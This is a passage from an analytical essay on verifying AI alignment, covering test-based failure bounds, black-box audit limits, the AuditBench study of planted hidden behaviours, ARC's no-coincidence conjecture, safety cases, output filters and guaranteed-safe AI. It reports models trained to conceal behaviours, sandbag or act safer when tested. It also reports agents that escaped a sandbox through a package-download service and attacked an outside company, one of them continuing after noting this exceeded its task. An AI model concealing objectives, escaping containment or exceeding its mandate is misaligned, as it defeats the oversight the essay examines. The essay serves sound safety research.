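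If people use the model 100 million times a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 means 30,000 failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 10,000 trials can't show this.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures at that rate, with 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

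The last row needs as many trials as three days of actual use. One failure in 10,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from about 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000, but it disproves any claim that the model never fails.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write 100 prompts and reword each one 100 times, they have 10,000 trials, but the model may handle all the rewordings of a prompt in the same way. If it does, the test gives about as much information as 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3%. A clean result also gives little information about new requests if developers train the model on the requests it failed and then repeat the same test.

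Evaluators also have to recognise failures when they occur. If an automated grader detects only half of them, a record with no detected failures is consistent with a true failure rate of about 6 in 10,000. Agarwal points out that evaluators have no direct measure of alignment to calibrate such graders against, so they know the size of this error only from experience.

The bound covers only the kinds of requests that the testers sampled. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, reports that during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company observed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access.

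A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models on texts that describe evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model's ability to recognise a test can inflate its measured safety. More trials of the same kind would not correct this error, because it would affect every trial.

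### What finite observations leave open

Agarwal proves that no sound verifier relying on finitely many observations can pass every aligned model. The proof assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned model and some misaligned model give the same outputs on all of them. A verifier that relies only on these outputs must give both models the same verdict. A sound verifier never passes a misaligned model, so it cannot pass the aligned one either.

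For the DELETE rule and arbitrary programs, the same reasoning gives a stronger result: a sound verifier that sees only outputs can never pass any program. If a program returns OK on every input the auditors try, another program returns OK on those inputs and DELETE on all others. This is true for any finite set of tests, so an auditor who passes a model on such evidence accepts some risk of error.

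Agarwal illustrates the theorem with a simple class of models. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the model outputs 1 if the input is above its threshold θ and 0 otherwise. A model counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of this range, which means θ is at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't distinguish an aligned model with θ = 0.04 from a misaligned one with θ = 0.06, because both output 1 every time.

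Agarwal uses this example to show that, for some choice of the limit on θ, a sound verifier that runs n tests refuses all the aligned models in an interval of width at least 1/(2(n + 1)). But this bound lets an adversary choose the limit after seeing where the tests are. An auditor who knows that the limit is 0.05 can test the input 0.05. If the output is 1, the threshold is below 0.05 and the model is aligned. If the output is 0, the model is misaligned unless its threshold is exactly 0.05.

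One test is enough here because the auditor knows that every model in the class has a single threshold. Knowledge of how models generalise can therefore replace many tests. Nobody has comparable knowledge of large language models, so the general theorem is a better guide to audits of those models than this example suggests.

Agarwal applies the theorem to every verifier that runs in polynomial time and argues that it would hold even if P = NP. This is true only of verifiers that have access to nothing but outputs. A verifier that reads the weights can prove properties of the model on inputs it never ran, as bound-calculating tools do. If P = NP, a fast exact verifier for ReLU networks would exist and would pass every network that satisfies a rule such as "the output never exceeds 1", even over infinitely many inputs.

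Agarwal's experiment doesn't support the wider claim either. It uses a network with two inputs and 32 hidden ReLUs, trained to keep its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. A method that calculates rough bounds could prove this for 49% of the square but not for larger parts of it. Agarwal attributes the gap to the theorem about finite observations, but the method never samples outputs, and it fails because its bounds are loose. Since 32 ReLUs in one layer divide the square into at most 529 regions, an exact verifier could check them all quickly.

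The theorem is still an important limit on black-box audits, in which auditors can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but can't examine its internals. Such audits also may not be able to establish a model's objective, even with a complete record of its behaviour. In the maze example, a lookup table and two planners with different objectives gave the same output on every input. If the record is finite, auditors also can't distinguish between models whose different objectives would affect their outputs only on untested inputs.

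Examining a model's internals may help, but it does not guarantee an answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives some reasons to think that, in theory, a model could have two quite different internal mechanisms that no efficient method can tell apart. It argues that this would be a serious problem for many approaches to alignment.

An auditor who infers a good objective from good behaviour assumes something about which objectives training tends to produce. The assumption may be reasonable, but the record of behaviour doesn't test it.

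### Searching for planted behaviours

To measure how well auditors find hidden objectives, researchers train a model to have a particular objective or behaviour and conceal it, then give the model to auditors who don't know what it was trained to conceal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective in one such experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025). The objective was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by unintended means. In a similar study by Taylor and colleagues (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability.

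Three successes out of four show that such an audit can work, but four attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The same people also cannot repeat the experiment once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built a larger set of targets. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Ordinary testing can miss the last of these, because it would not appear in a test where no user mentions an employer.

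They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, in two ways:

- **Conversations.** They trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** They trained the model on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the behaviour appeared.

At first, many of the models readily confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues then used two methods to train them to conceal the behaviour. One taught the models to imitate answers that reveal nothing, and the other also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

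The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess was right. The agent audited each target 16 times with each set of tools.

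| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes openings that the target must use for its answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's internal activity that is meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

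Success rates also depended heavily on how the target was trained. Averaged over all the tools, they were 51.3% for models that learned from documents and then imitated unrevealing answers, and 22.2% for models that learned from conversations and were penalized for confessing. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits in the first group. In the second group, no tool was more than 2.1 percentage points better than ordinary chat.

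Tools that examine the target's internals gave mixed results. In the easiest group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made the agent slightly less successful on models penalised for confessing. They were sometimes very useful for particular behaviours. One target in the easiest group was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with a tool that breaks internal activity down into recognisable features, and 14 with a tool that describes the activity in words.

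The agent often had the evidence it needed but failed to use it. In two thirds of the audits where it could ask the target to continue a text, it never did. One target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. An internal tool detected features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The success rates therefore depend on the auditor as well as the tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help using the tools.

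These rates determine how much we learn from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose we initially think a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5% if the audit detects 58% of hidden objectives, but only to about 8% if it detects 22%.

AuditBench does not establish which figure to use for a new model. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their training methods best represents the difficulty of auditing future models. They also warn that their targets may be too easy to audit. Training on a narrow set of examples changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internals, whereas an objective that emerged during ordinary training might be spread more widely.

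Failures on planted behaviours are more informative than successes. If a method misses a behaviour that researchers planted with standard training techniques, we know that it can miss hidden behaviours. If it finds the behaviour, it may only have detected a side effect of the planting. The results also come mainly from one base model. Every target model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. False alarms are a concern because models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have.

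### Explanations that are weaker than proofs

Testing relies on untested inputs resembling tested ones, while a proof may be too long to write down or too hard to find. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a method between the two. Its approach starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect someone to be able to explain why.

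The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits. Each circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It is reversible, meaning different inputs always give different outputs. The circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

A random circuit would have P, meaning that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros, only by an extraordinary coincidence. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs behaved like random numbers, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 that do. The probability of getting none is about 10^−445. But some circuits have P for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has P because any input ending in ten zeros gives an output ending in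 ten ones.

**The computational no-coincidence conjecture.** There is a polynomial-time algorithm V that receives a circuit C and a text π, such that:

- for every circuit C with the property P, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all.

The text π serves as an explanation. If V also had to reject every explanation for every circuit without P, then π would be a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP, since every question in coNP would then have short proofs, including whether a ReLU network complies with a rule on all its inputs.

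To show that P is this hard to establish, ARC starts with a logical formula on n variables. It builds a circuit that checks whether the first n bits of the input make the formula true. If they do, the circuit returns the input unchanged, and otherwise it flips the last n bits. The circuit therefore has P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote has "satisfiable", which is a slip, but the conclusion about hardness is correct.)

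V avoids this difficulty because it may accept explanations for some circuits that lack P. ARC gives an example where it must do so. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n bits with no recognisable pattern. There are only 2^n cases to consider, each with a 1 in 2^n chance of breaking P, so about 37% of such circuits have P by chance. ARC expects no further explanation for why these circuits have P. V must therefore accept the unchanged first n bits as a sufficient explanation, and this means it also accepts the 63% of such circuits that lack P.

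V is therefore not a sound verifier. An auditor with an accepted explanation would know that there is a recognisable reason for the property to hold, but not whether it holds. The 99% in the conjecture also doesn't measure how often V would be wrong about trained models, because it applies to random circuits, and training makes a model far from random.

If the conjecture is true, every circuit with P has a short explanation, but the auditor might have no practical way to find it. The conjecture also concerns only one property of one type of circuit. It would matter mainly as evidence for ARC's wider view that surprising behaviour in a neural network always has a structural explanation that an algorithm can check, even if no person could understand it. ARC says it may lose faith in this view and change its research direction if the conjecture is false.

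Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, take a step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They show that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if their activation function averages zero over normally distributed inputs. This is true of tanh and of a ReLU shifted down by about 0.4, but not of an ordinary ReLU. They suggest that the rare property in the conjecture could be that no input in a given set makes every output negative. If short explanations exist for such properties, that would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a network, but if they don't, networks that nobody can explain may be common.

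The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on estimating how often a model fails. Its *Competing with sampling* illustrates the advantage of knowing a model's structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. If we know from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results to get 10^−18. Observing one catastrophe by random testing would take about 10^18 samples.

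ARC proposes that, with a suitable explanation of a network, an algorithm can always estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm isn't allowed to assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, the algorithm can't infer that the average is close to 1 unless the explanation gives a reason for this. ARC hopes that an algorithm that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

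The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of multi-layer perceptrons more efficiently than sampling. But this result holds on average over random weights. For networks with special structure, such as trained ones, the author says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case.

Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can efficiently learn more from its code than from its outputs. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, studying them would reveal no more than testing the model. ARC therefore plans to observe the structure as it forms during training. An outside auditor could not do this with only the finished weights and would need access to the developer's training process.

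### What developers claim after an audit

Developers publish audit results mainly as measured rates and judgements of risk. One example Agarwal examines is OpenAI's 2023 statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. That figure compares the two models on OpenAI's own test prompts, and it implies no limit on how often either model fails on other prompts. Agarwal recommends that any safety claim specify the inputs, standard and error rate it covers, and what it leaves out.

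A safety case combines such evidence into an argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument therefore allows for some remaining risk and applies only in that context. A safety case could include a mathematical proof about part of a system but doesn't need one, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent people from writing safety cases.

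In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable. OpenAI also recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds at which such recognition would block further progress.

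By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. Reviewers judge whether the evidence about the model's behaviour and the controls around it, such as sandboxes and monitoring, are together sufficient for its capabilities and access. OpenAI says these requirements give it "greater confidence" to proceed. Reviewers are making a graded judgement about a model in a particular setting, which does not certify that the model is aligned.

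OpenAI tightened this process after an incident in July 2026 that refuted a claim about containment. According to Kang and Kim, the company was testing agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment, with its production safeguards switched off. The agents escaped through a service for downloading software packages, the only part of the environment that could reach the internet, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

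The claim that agents cannot leave the sandbox covers every possible attempt, so one escape refuted it, however many tests the sandbox had passed. A statistical bound from those tests would not have helped, because the agents were searching for a way out and could find a weakness that random trials would almost never reach.

The escape shows that the sandbox failed, but the agents' conduct is also evidence about their alignment. Großmann cites an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called the attack a "misalignment incident". One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope of the task, then added that its peers were doing it and wrote, "We should continue".

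Kang and Kim conclude that passing tests provides no assurance of safety, because they define a claim as assured only if someone has formally proved it. This definition suits a claim that must hold against any attacker, but it is too strict for a claim about failure rates in ordinary use, where random tests do provide evidence.

Since the incident, OpenAI has cut its training systems off from the live internet, and it monitors its frontier models in most settings instead of relying on sandboxes alone. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape. These attempts are a much harder test than random trials, because the models search for weaknesses as an attacker would. Failed attempts show only that those models found no way out in the time they had, and a more capable model might still find one.

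## Guarantees built in by design

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should guarantee alignment through a model's architecture instead of trying to establish it after the model is built. They propose filtering the model's outputs, assembling the model from parts that come with proofs, and forcing the model to stop. The article reports no experiments, so the only support for these proposals is its reasoning. Each proposal can provide a guarantee, but a narrower one than the word "alignment" suggests.

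### Filtering the output

The filter runs a model M on an input and passes the output to the judge function J:

```
def filtered(i):
    o = M(i)
    if J(i, o) == 1:
        return o
    return substitute(i)
```

The substitute is an output that J accepts for that input. The program can return only two things, and J accepts both, so alignment follows immediately, without anyone having to examine M. The earlier filter, which replaced any text containing DELETE with OK, was a special case.

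Melo and colleagues apply the filter only to models that always halt. This condition is unnecessary on the lenient reading, since a filtered model that never answers still counts as aligned. On the strict reading, we can add a time limit and return the substitute when M exceeds it. For the DELETE rule, any time limit must cut off some models that would have given acceptable answers. Otherwise, an algorithm could list a program for every strictly aligned function, which we have seen is impossible.

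One fixed substitute may not suit every input. The output OK always works under the DELETE rule. But suppose J requires an ambulance call in an emergency and rejects one at any other time. The filter then has to try different outputs until J accepts one. This search always ends, because every input has an acceptable output, but it may take a long time and return something useless.

Melo and colleagues illustrate the idea with an image classifier that should return the probability that a picture shows a cat. If the network returns 1.7, a final step can clip this to 1. The output is then always between 0 and 1, but the classifier now reports complete certainty that the picture shows a cat, when it may show a dog. The guarantee covers only the output's range because this J checks nothing else.

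With the filter, the whole difficulty therefore lies in defining J, which Melo and colleagues accept is the main problem in practice. A judge that only checks for the word DELETE accepts ETELED, so a user can ask for the word backwards and then reverse it. They describe this kind of misuse, in which someone translates a request into a form the model accepts and then translates the answer back.

If the model writes programs, the J we want may be impossible to compute, like the earlier judge that accepted exactly the programs that stop. The filter avoids Rice's theorem for the model, but the theorem still applies to the programs the model writes. A filter for a coding agent therefore has to use a stricter judge that also rejects some harmless programs.

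### Filters that learn what to block

Melo and colleagues compare their filter with Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained models that detect and block potentially harmful outputs. These use the same arrangement, with a learned classifier K in place of J. The filtered system is certain to return only outputs that K accepts, but there is no proof that K accepts only outputs that J would accept.

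The guarantee would still hold if K rejected some outputs that J accepts, as long as K never accepted an output that J rejects. Formal verifiers can prove properties of this kind for small neural networks. The proof also requires a precise J, and developers usually train a classifier because they don't have one.

Even without a proof, the filter can greatly reduce the failure rate. Suppose that a model gives an unacceptable answer to one request in 1,000 and the classifier blocks 99% of those answers. The failure rate drops to one in 100,000, or 1,000 failures a day at 100 million daily requests. If the classifier also blocks 0.5% of acceptable answers, it replaces about 500,000 acceptable answers a day. The 99% figure is an average over the outputs that testers tried, and an attacker will look for the other 1%. When the outputs are programs, Pérez-Acle's limits on fast verifiers apply to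 learned classifiers too.

### Assembling a model from proven parts

The second proposal starts with a finite set of models that have the desired property and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Developers can build infinitely many models by applying these operations, and every one will have the property. The reasoning is sound, but the condition on the operations is hard to meet because two acceptable models can easily combine into an unacceptable one.

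Outputs that each follow a rule can break it when combined. In an earlier example, a database joined the outputs DEL and ETE into DELETE. Similarly, suppose a hospital allows software to change a prescribed dose by at most 10%. Two programs that each raise the dose by 10% both comply, but if the second works on the result of the first, a dose of 100 mg becomes 110 mg and then 121 mg, which is 21% above the prescribed dose.

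| Property of each part | How the parts combine | Does the whole have the property? |
|---|---|---|
| Never outputs DELETE | The second part receives the first part's output | Yes, because only the second part's output leaves the system |
| Never outputs DELETE | The system joins both outputs | Not always |
| Changes a dose by at most 10% | The second part receives the first part's output | Not always |
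| Never raises a dose | The second part receives the first part's output | Yes |
| Always halts | The second part receives the first part's output | Yes |
| Always halts | A loop repeats the part until its output meets some condition | Not always |

Developers can often repair a failure by proving something stronger about each part. If no part ever outputs the letter D, the joined text can't contain DELETE, but the system also can't write harmless words such as "good". If each of the two dosing programs changes the dose by at most 4.8%, the total change stays below 10%.

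The stronger property is harder to identify for the parts of a language model. Combining layers preserves halting, as Melo and colleagues point out, but a single layer only turns some numbers into others, and no natural condition on one layer corresponds to giving acceptable answers. They say they intend to apply the method to language models but don't yet describe suitable parts.

Melo and colleagues describe the models built this way as a countable set, but so is the set of all programs. The important difference is that each of these models comes with a record of its construction, which a verifier can check. Without the record, it may be impossible to recognise such a model. Pérez-Acle likewise points out that an algorithm that can generate every program on a list of permitted programs may not be able to decide whether a given program is on it.

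### Forcing the model to stop

The third proposal is to ensure that the system reaches a final state. The simplest method is a counter in the surrounding software that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues also describe a hidden parameter inside the model that eventually makes every output the same. The system may keep running after that, as long as it can't leave a small set of final states. For example, software might keep appending "Wait" to a reasoning model's text, but the system can't do anything new if the model answers each time with another end marker.

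A counter works regardless of the model's goals, because the model can't affect it. But Melo and colleagues go too far when they say that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. The system's inputs must also be limited, as we saw with the program that always halts but accepts inputs of any length. They also acknowledge that even when alignment is decidable, the answer may be "misaligned".

They suggest limits that would reduce the number of possible steps to something like 2^80, which they call tractable. A useful limit has to be far lower, because a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to perform that many, and a million such computers would need 38 years.

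Stopping can also cause harm. If the counter runs out after an agent withdraws money from one account but before it deposits the money in another, the money is missing from both. Melo and colleagues therefore want few enough final states, perhaps 32, for specialists to examine each one. A counter also doesn't stop anything the agent started elsewhere, such as a script on another computer, unless that computer has its own limit.

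### A penalty for taking time

Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a reason to stop. Its utility would be U = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with the running time t. Suppose a robot fills a tank in ten minutes, earns 10 points for each minute of filling, and pays 1 point for each minute it runs:

| Robot stops after | Reward | Cost | Utility |
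|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 11 minutes | 100 | 11 | 89 |
| 200 minutes | 100 | 200 | −100 |

A robot that maximises U stops after ten minutes. Without the cost, it would have no reason to prefer ten minutes to 200.

Melo and colleagues require C to keep increasing and, after some time T, to exceed the reward for every state. These two conditions do not quite guarantee that the robot stops. Suppose the reward after t minutes is 100 − 2/t and the cost is 101 − 1/t. The cost always increases and always exceeds the reward, but the utility is −1 − 1/t, which rises forever. The robot can always do slightly better by continuing, so it never stops. To rule this out, the cost must grow without limit, as their recommended exponential penalty does. The reward must also have an upper limit, which the second condition already implies.

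Even a correct penalty guarantees only that stopping is the best choice for an agent that maximises U. Training may produce an agent that does something else. Suppose one robot learns to weigh time against reward, while another learns to stop when a sensor reads "full". If the sensor works throughout training, both stop after ten minutes and earn the same score. If the sensor later sticks, the first robot still stops, but the second keeps pouring even as U falls, because it never calculates U.

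Melo and colleagues argue for the penalty with a similar case, in which overflowing water prevents an agent from measuring the level. The penalty helps there only if the agent has learned to care about time. It therefore depends on inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained agent to follow the objective its developers wrote down, which the penalty was meant to help solve. An external counter would stop both robots whatever they had learned.

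### Systems that already work this way

Some widely used software gives guarantees of this kind by rejecting or interrupting programs, and Pérez-Acle explains how several examples are consistent with the impossibility results.

eBPF lets people load small programs into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to inspect network traffic. A mistake there could crash the whole computer. Before the kernel runs a program, a verifier follows the paths through its code and keeps track of the range of values that each variable can take, much as a neural network verifier does. It admits the program only if it can establish that every path ends and stays within permitted memory. It may therefore refuse a useful program that follows a list to its end, even if the list never has more than ten entries, because nothing in the code limits the list's length. The programmer can usually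 fix this by limiting the loop to 100 steps, say.

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs submitted by its users, charges for each operation in units called gas. The sender of a transaction sets a limit on how much gas it can use. If the gas runs out, Ethereum undoes the transaction's changes but keeps the fee, so no payment is left half-finished. The limit also cuts off programs that would have finished with more gas. A program that refunds 50,000 customers in a single transaction may run out, so its developer has to send the refunds in batches. Gas guarantees that a program stops, but the program can still send money to the wrong person before it reaches the limit.

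In a third approach, proof-carrying code, a program's author supplies a proof that it follows the recipient's rules. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, credit the idea to George Necula's 1998 thesis and say that early applications proved fairly simple properties, such as type safety, which prevents a program from treating one kind of data as another. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for Metamath, a system for formal proofs, that has 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the proof's length.

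This approach excludes every safe program whose author can't find a proof. The Goldbach program would remain excluded until someone proved the conjecture.

Another option is to leave the program unchanged and block the forbidden action when the program attempts it. In the DELETE example, the company could give the model a database account that has no permission to delete records. That account then could not delete records, whatever the model outputs, as long as the database enforces its permissions correctly. Rice's theorem does not apply to this guarantee because it is about the database, not the model.

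### Proofs about the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof-carrying code to powerful AI and to the equipment it could misuse. Secure hardware would check a proof before allowing an action, so without one a graphics processor would not run code and a drone would not fly. AI could write the code and the proofs, but not the program that checks them. The code's recipient would not need to trust the AI, because even a very capable system can't produce a valid proof of a false statement.

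They argue that this is the only path to safe control of very capable AI. Their argument rests partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every mathematical structure where a set of axioms holds can be proved from those axioms. They infer, since computers have finitely many states, that a safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may find out how.

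This is correct in principle for a finite machine that we can describe exactly, because checking all its states either finds a violation or proves there is none. But the check may take more steps than any computer could ever carry out, so a system can be safe even though nobody will ever have a usable proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader programme with three components. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. A judge function J has no world model. It can check that a car's program outputs the command to brake, but checking whether the car stops in time requires a model of the road and the brakes.

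The guarantee may be a proof that harm never occurs or an upper limit on its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with informal tests near the bottom. Only the top three levels provide strong guarantees. At level 8, the verifier calculates how much of the system it has not yet covered. At level 9 it gives a sound limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read.

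A guarantee of this kind is only as reliable as the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan with a proof will succeed with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% for an error rate of one in a million but only 37% for an error rate of one in 1,000, even though the proof is equally valid in both cases.

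*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from one of the paper's co-authors, identifies a post by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantial critiques. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone could build a good enough world model. A proof applies to a mathematical description, so someone has to know the rules that govern the relevant part of the world, measure its present state, and make sure that the real machine matches the description. How hard this is depends on the claim. For a machine that synthesises DNA, a developer might try to prove any of these:

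| Claim | What the proof has to describe |
|---|---|
| Nobody can operate the machine without a valid password | The software and the chip it runs on |
| The machine never makes a sequence on a fixed list | The same, and the parts that assemble the DNA |
| Nothing the machine makes ever harms anyone | All of this, human biology, and what people do with the product |

Dalrymple and colleagues list the first two kinds of claim among the easier early targets. Tegmark and Omohundro also want something like the third, since they envisage AI that designs only biological molecules that are provably safe for humans. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says such a biological proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and notes that the function of much human RNA is still unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even with perfect physics, we can't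 tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

*On Controllability of AI* quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This is less worrying than the gap in knowledge about biology and human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physical theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them.

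For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should allow a set of possible actions instead of predicting one, and that the verifier should check them all. A self-driving car's model could allow for a pedestrian walking in any direction at up to a certain speed, and the car would be cautious but could still drive. But if a chatbot's developer assumes that a reader may do anything with a text, almost no text is safe. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could describe human psychology in a way that is certain to include every real reaction. It is also hard to see how a chatbot verified against such a description could say anything useful.

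Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. This works if the developers know how uncertain they should be. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. But an AI planning harm has to predict only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every route to harm. A poisoner, for example, can predict what a large dose of arsenic will do without being able to predict the side effects of a new drug.

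Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can then monitor the assumptions. In their example of a self-driving car, software checks whether the conditions in the model still hold and switches to a backup if they don't. The guarantee holds only while the assumptions do, so monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, although one commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that it would be pointless if we really had one.

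Critics and supporters also disagree about how much the programme promises. Martinez Suñe denies that it attempts to guarantee failure rates of 0%, because the specification can itself allow a small probability of harm. This is a fair account of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, but the 0% goal fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they write of AI that provably never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons.

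The modelling problem remains open. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area but says that sound models of physical effects are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model and build a simpler symbolic version of it for a verifier to analyse. It cites work in which researchers could measure the error of such a simplification, but presents the complete system as a vision for future research.

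### Programs that AI writes and proves

Software is a more promising subject for proofs than biology, because a program's text describes it almost completely, but the proofs have taken enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which people wrote and proved correct. They hope that AI will make such work routine, and report that automatic provers went from solving 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022. The OpenAI agent that proved a contradiction in Lean is a sign of greater skill, but also a reason to keep the proof checker small and examine it carefully.

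Breaking a proof into parts can make it much easier to find. If a proof consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, there are about a trillion candidates, but only about two million if it splits into two independent halves of 20 choices. Tegmark and Omohundro expect this to help because programmers already divide large programs into small functions and have a reason to think each one correct.

A proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Suppose an AI has to write a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker will accept the proof that it does. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Defining J presents the same difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep responsibility for specifications, with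 help from AI.

Translating a program from one language to another partly avoids this difficulty, because the original program serves as the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating C into Rust. No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function, but an AI can write the translation and a proof of equivalence together, and try again if a proof checker rejects the proof. At the time of their paper, researchers had solved some simple cases but not the general problem.

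Verified code may not be able to replace neural networks, however. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that it can, because they think networks are good at learning but have no special advantage in carrying out what they have learned. They propose that AI convert that knowledge into ordinary code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that the code might capture only part of the knowledge. A physicist can write down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognise their mother. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes AI tools for verified software but doubts that such software could compete with generally capable AI.

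### Whether the theorem favours design

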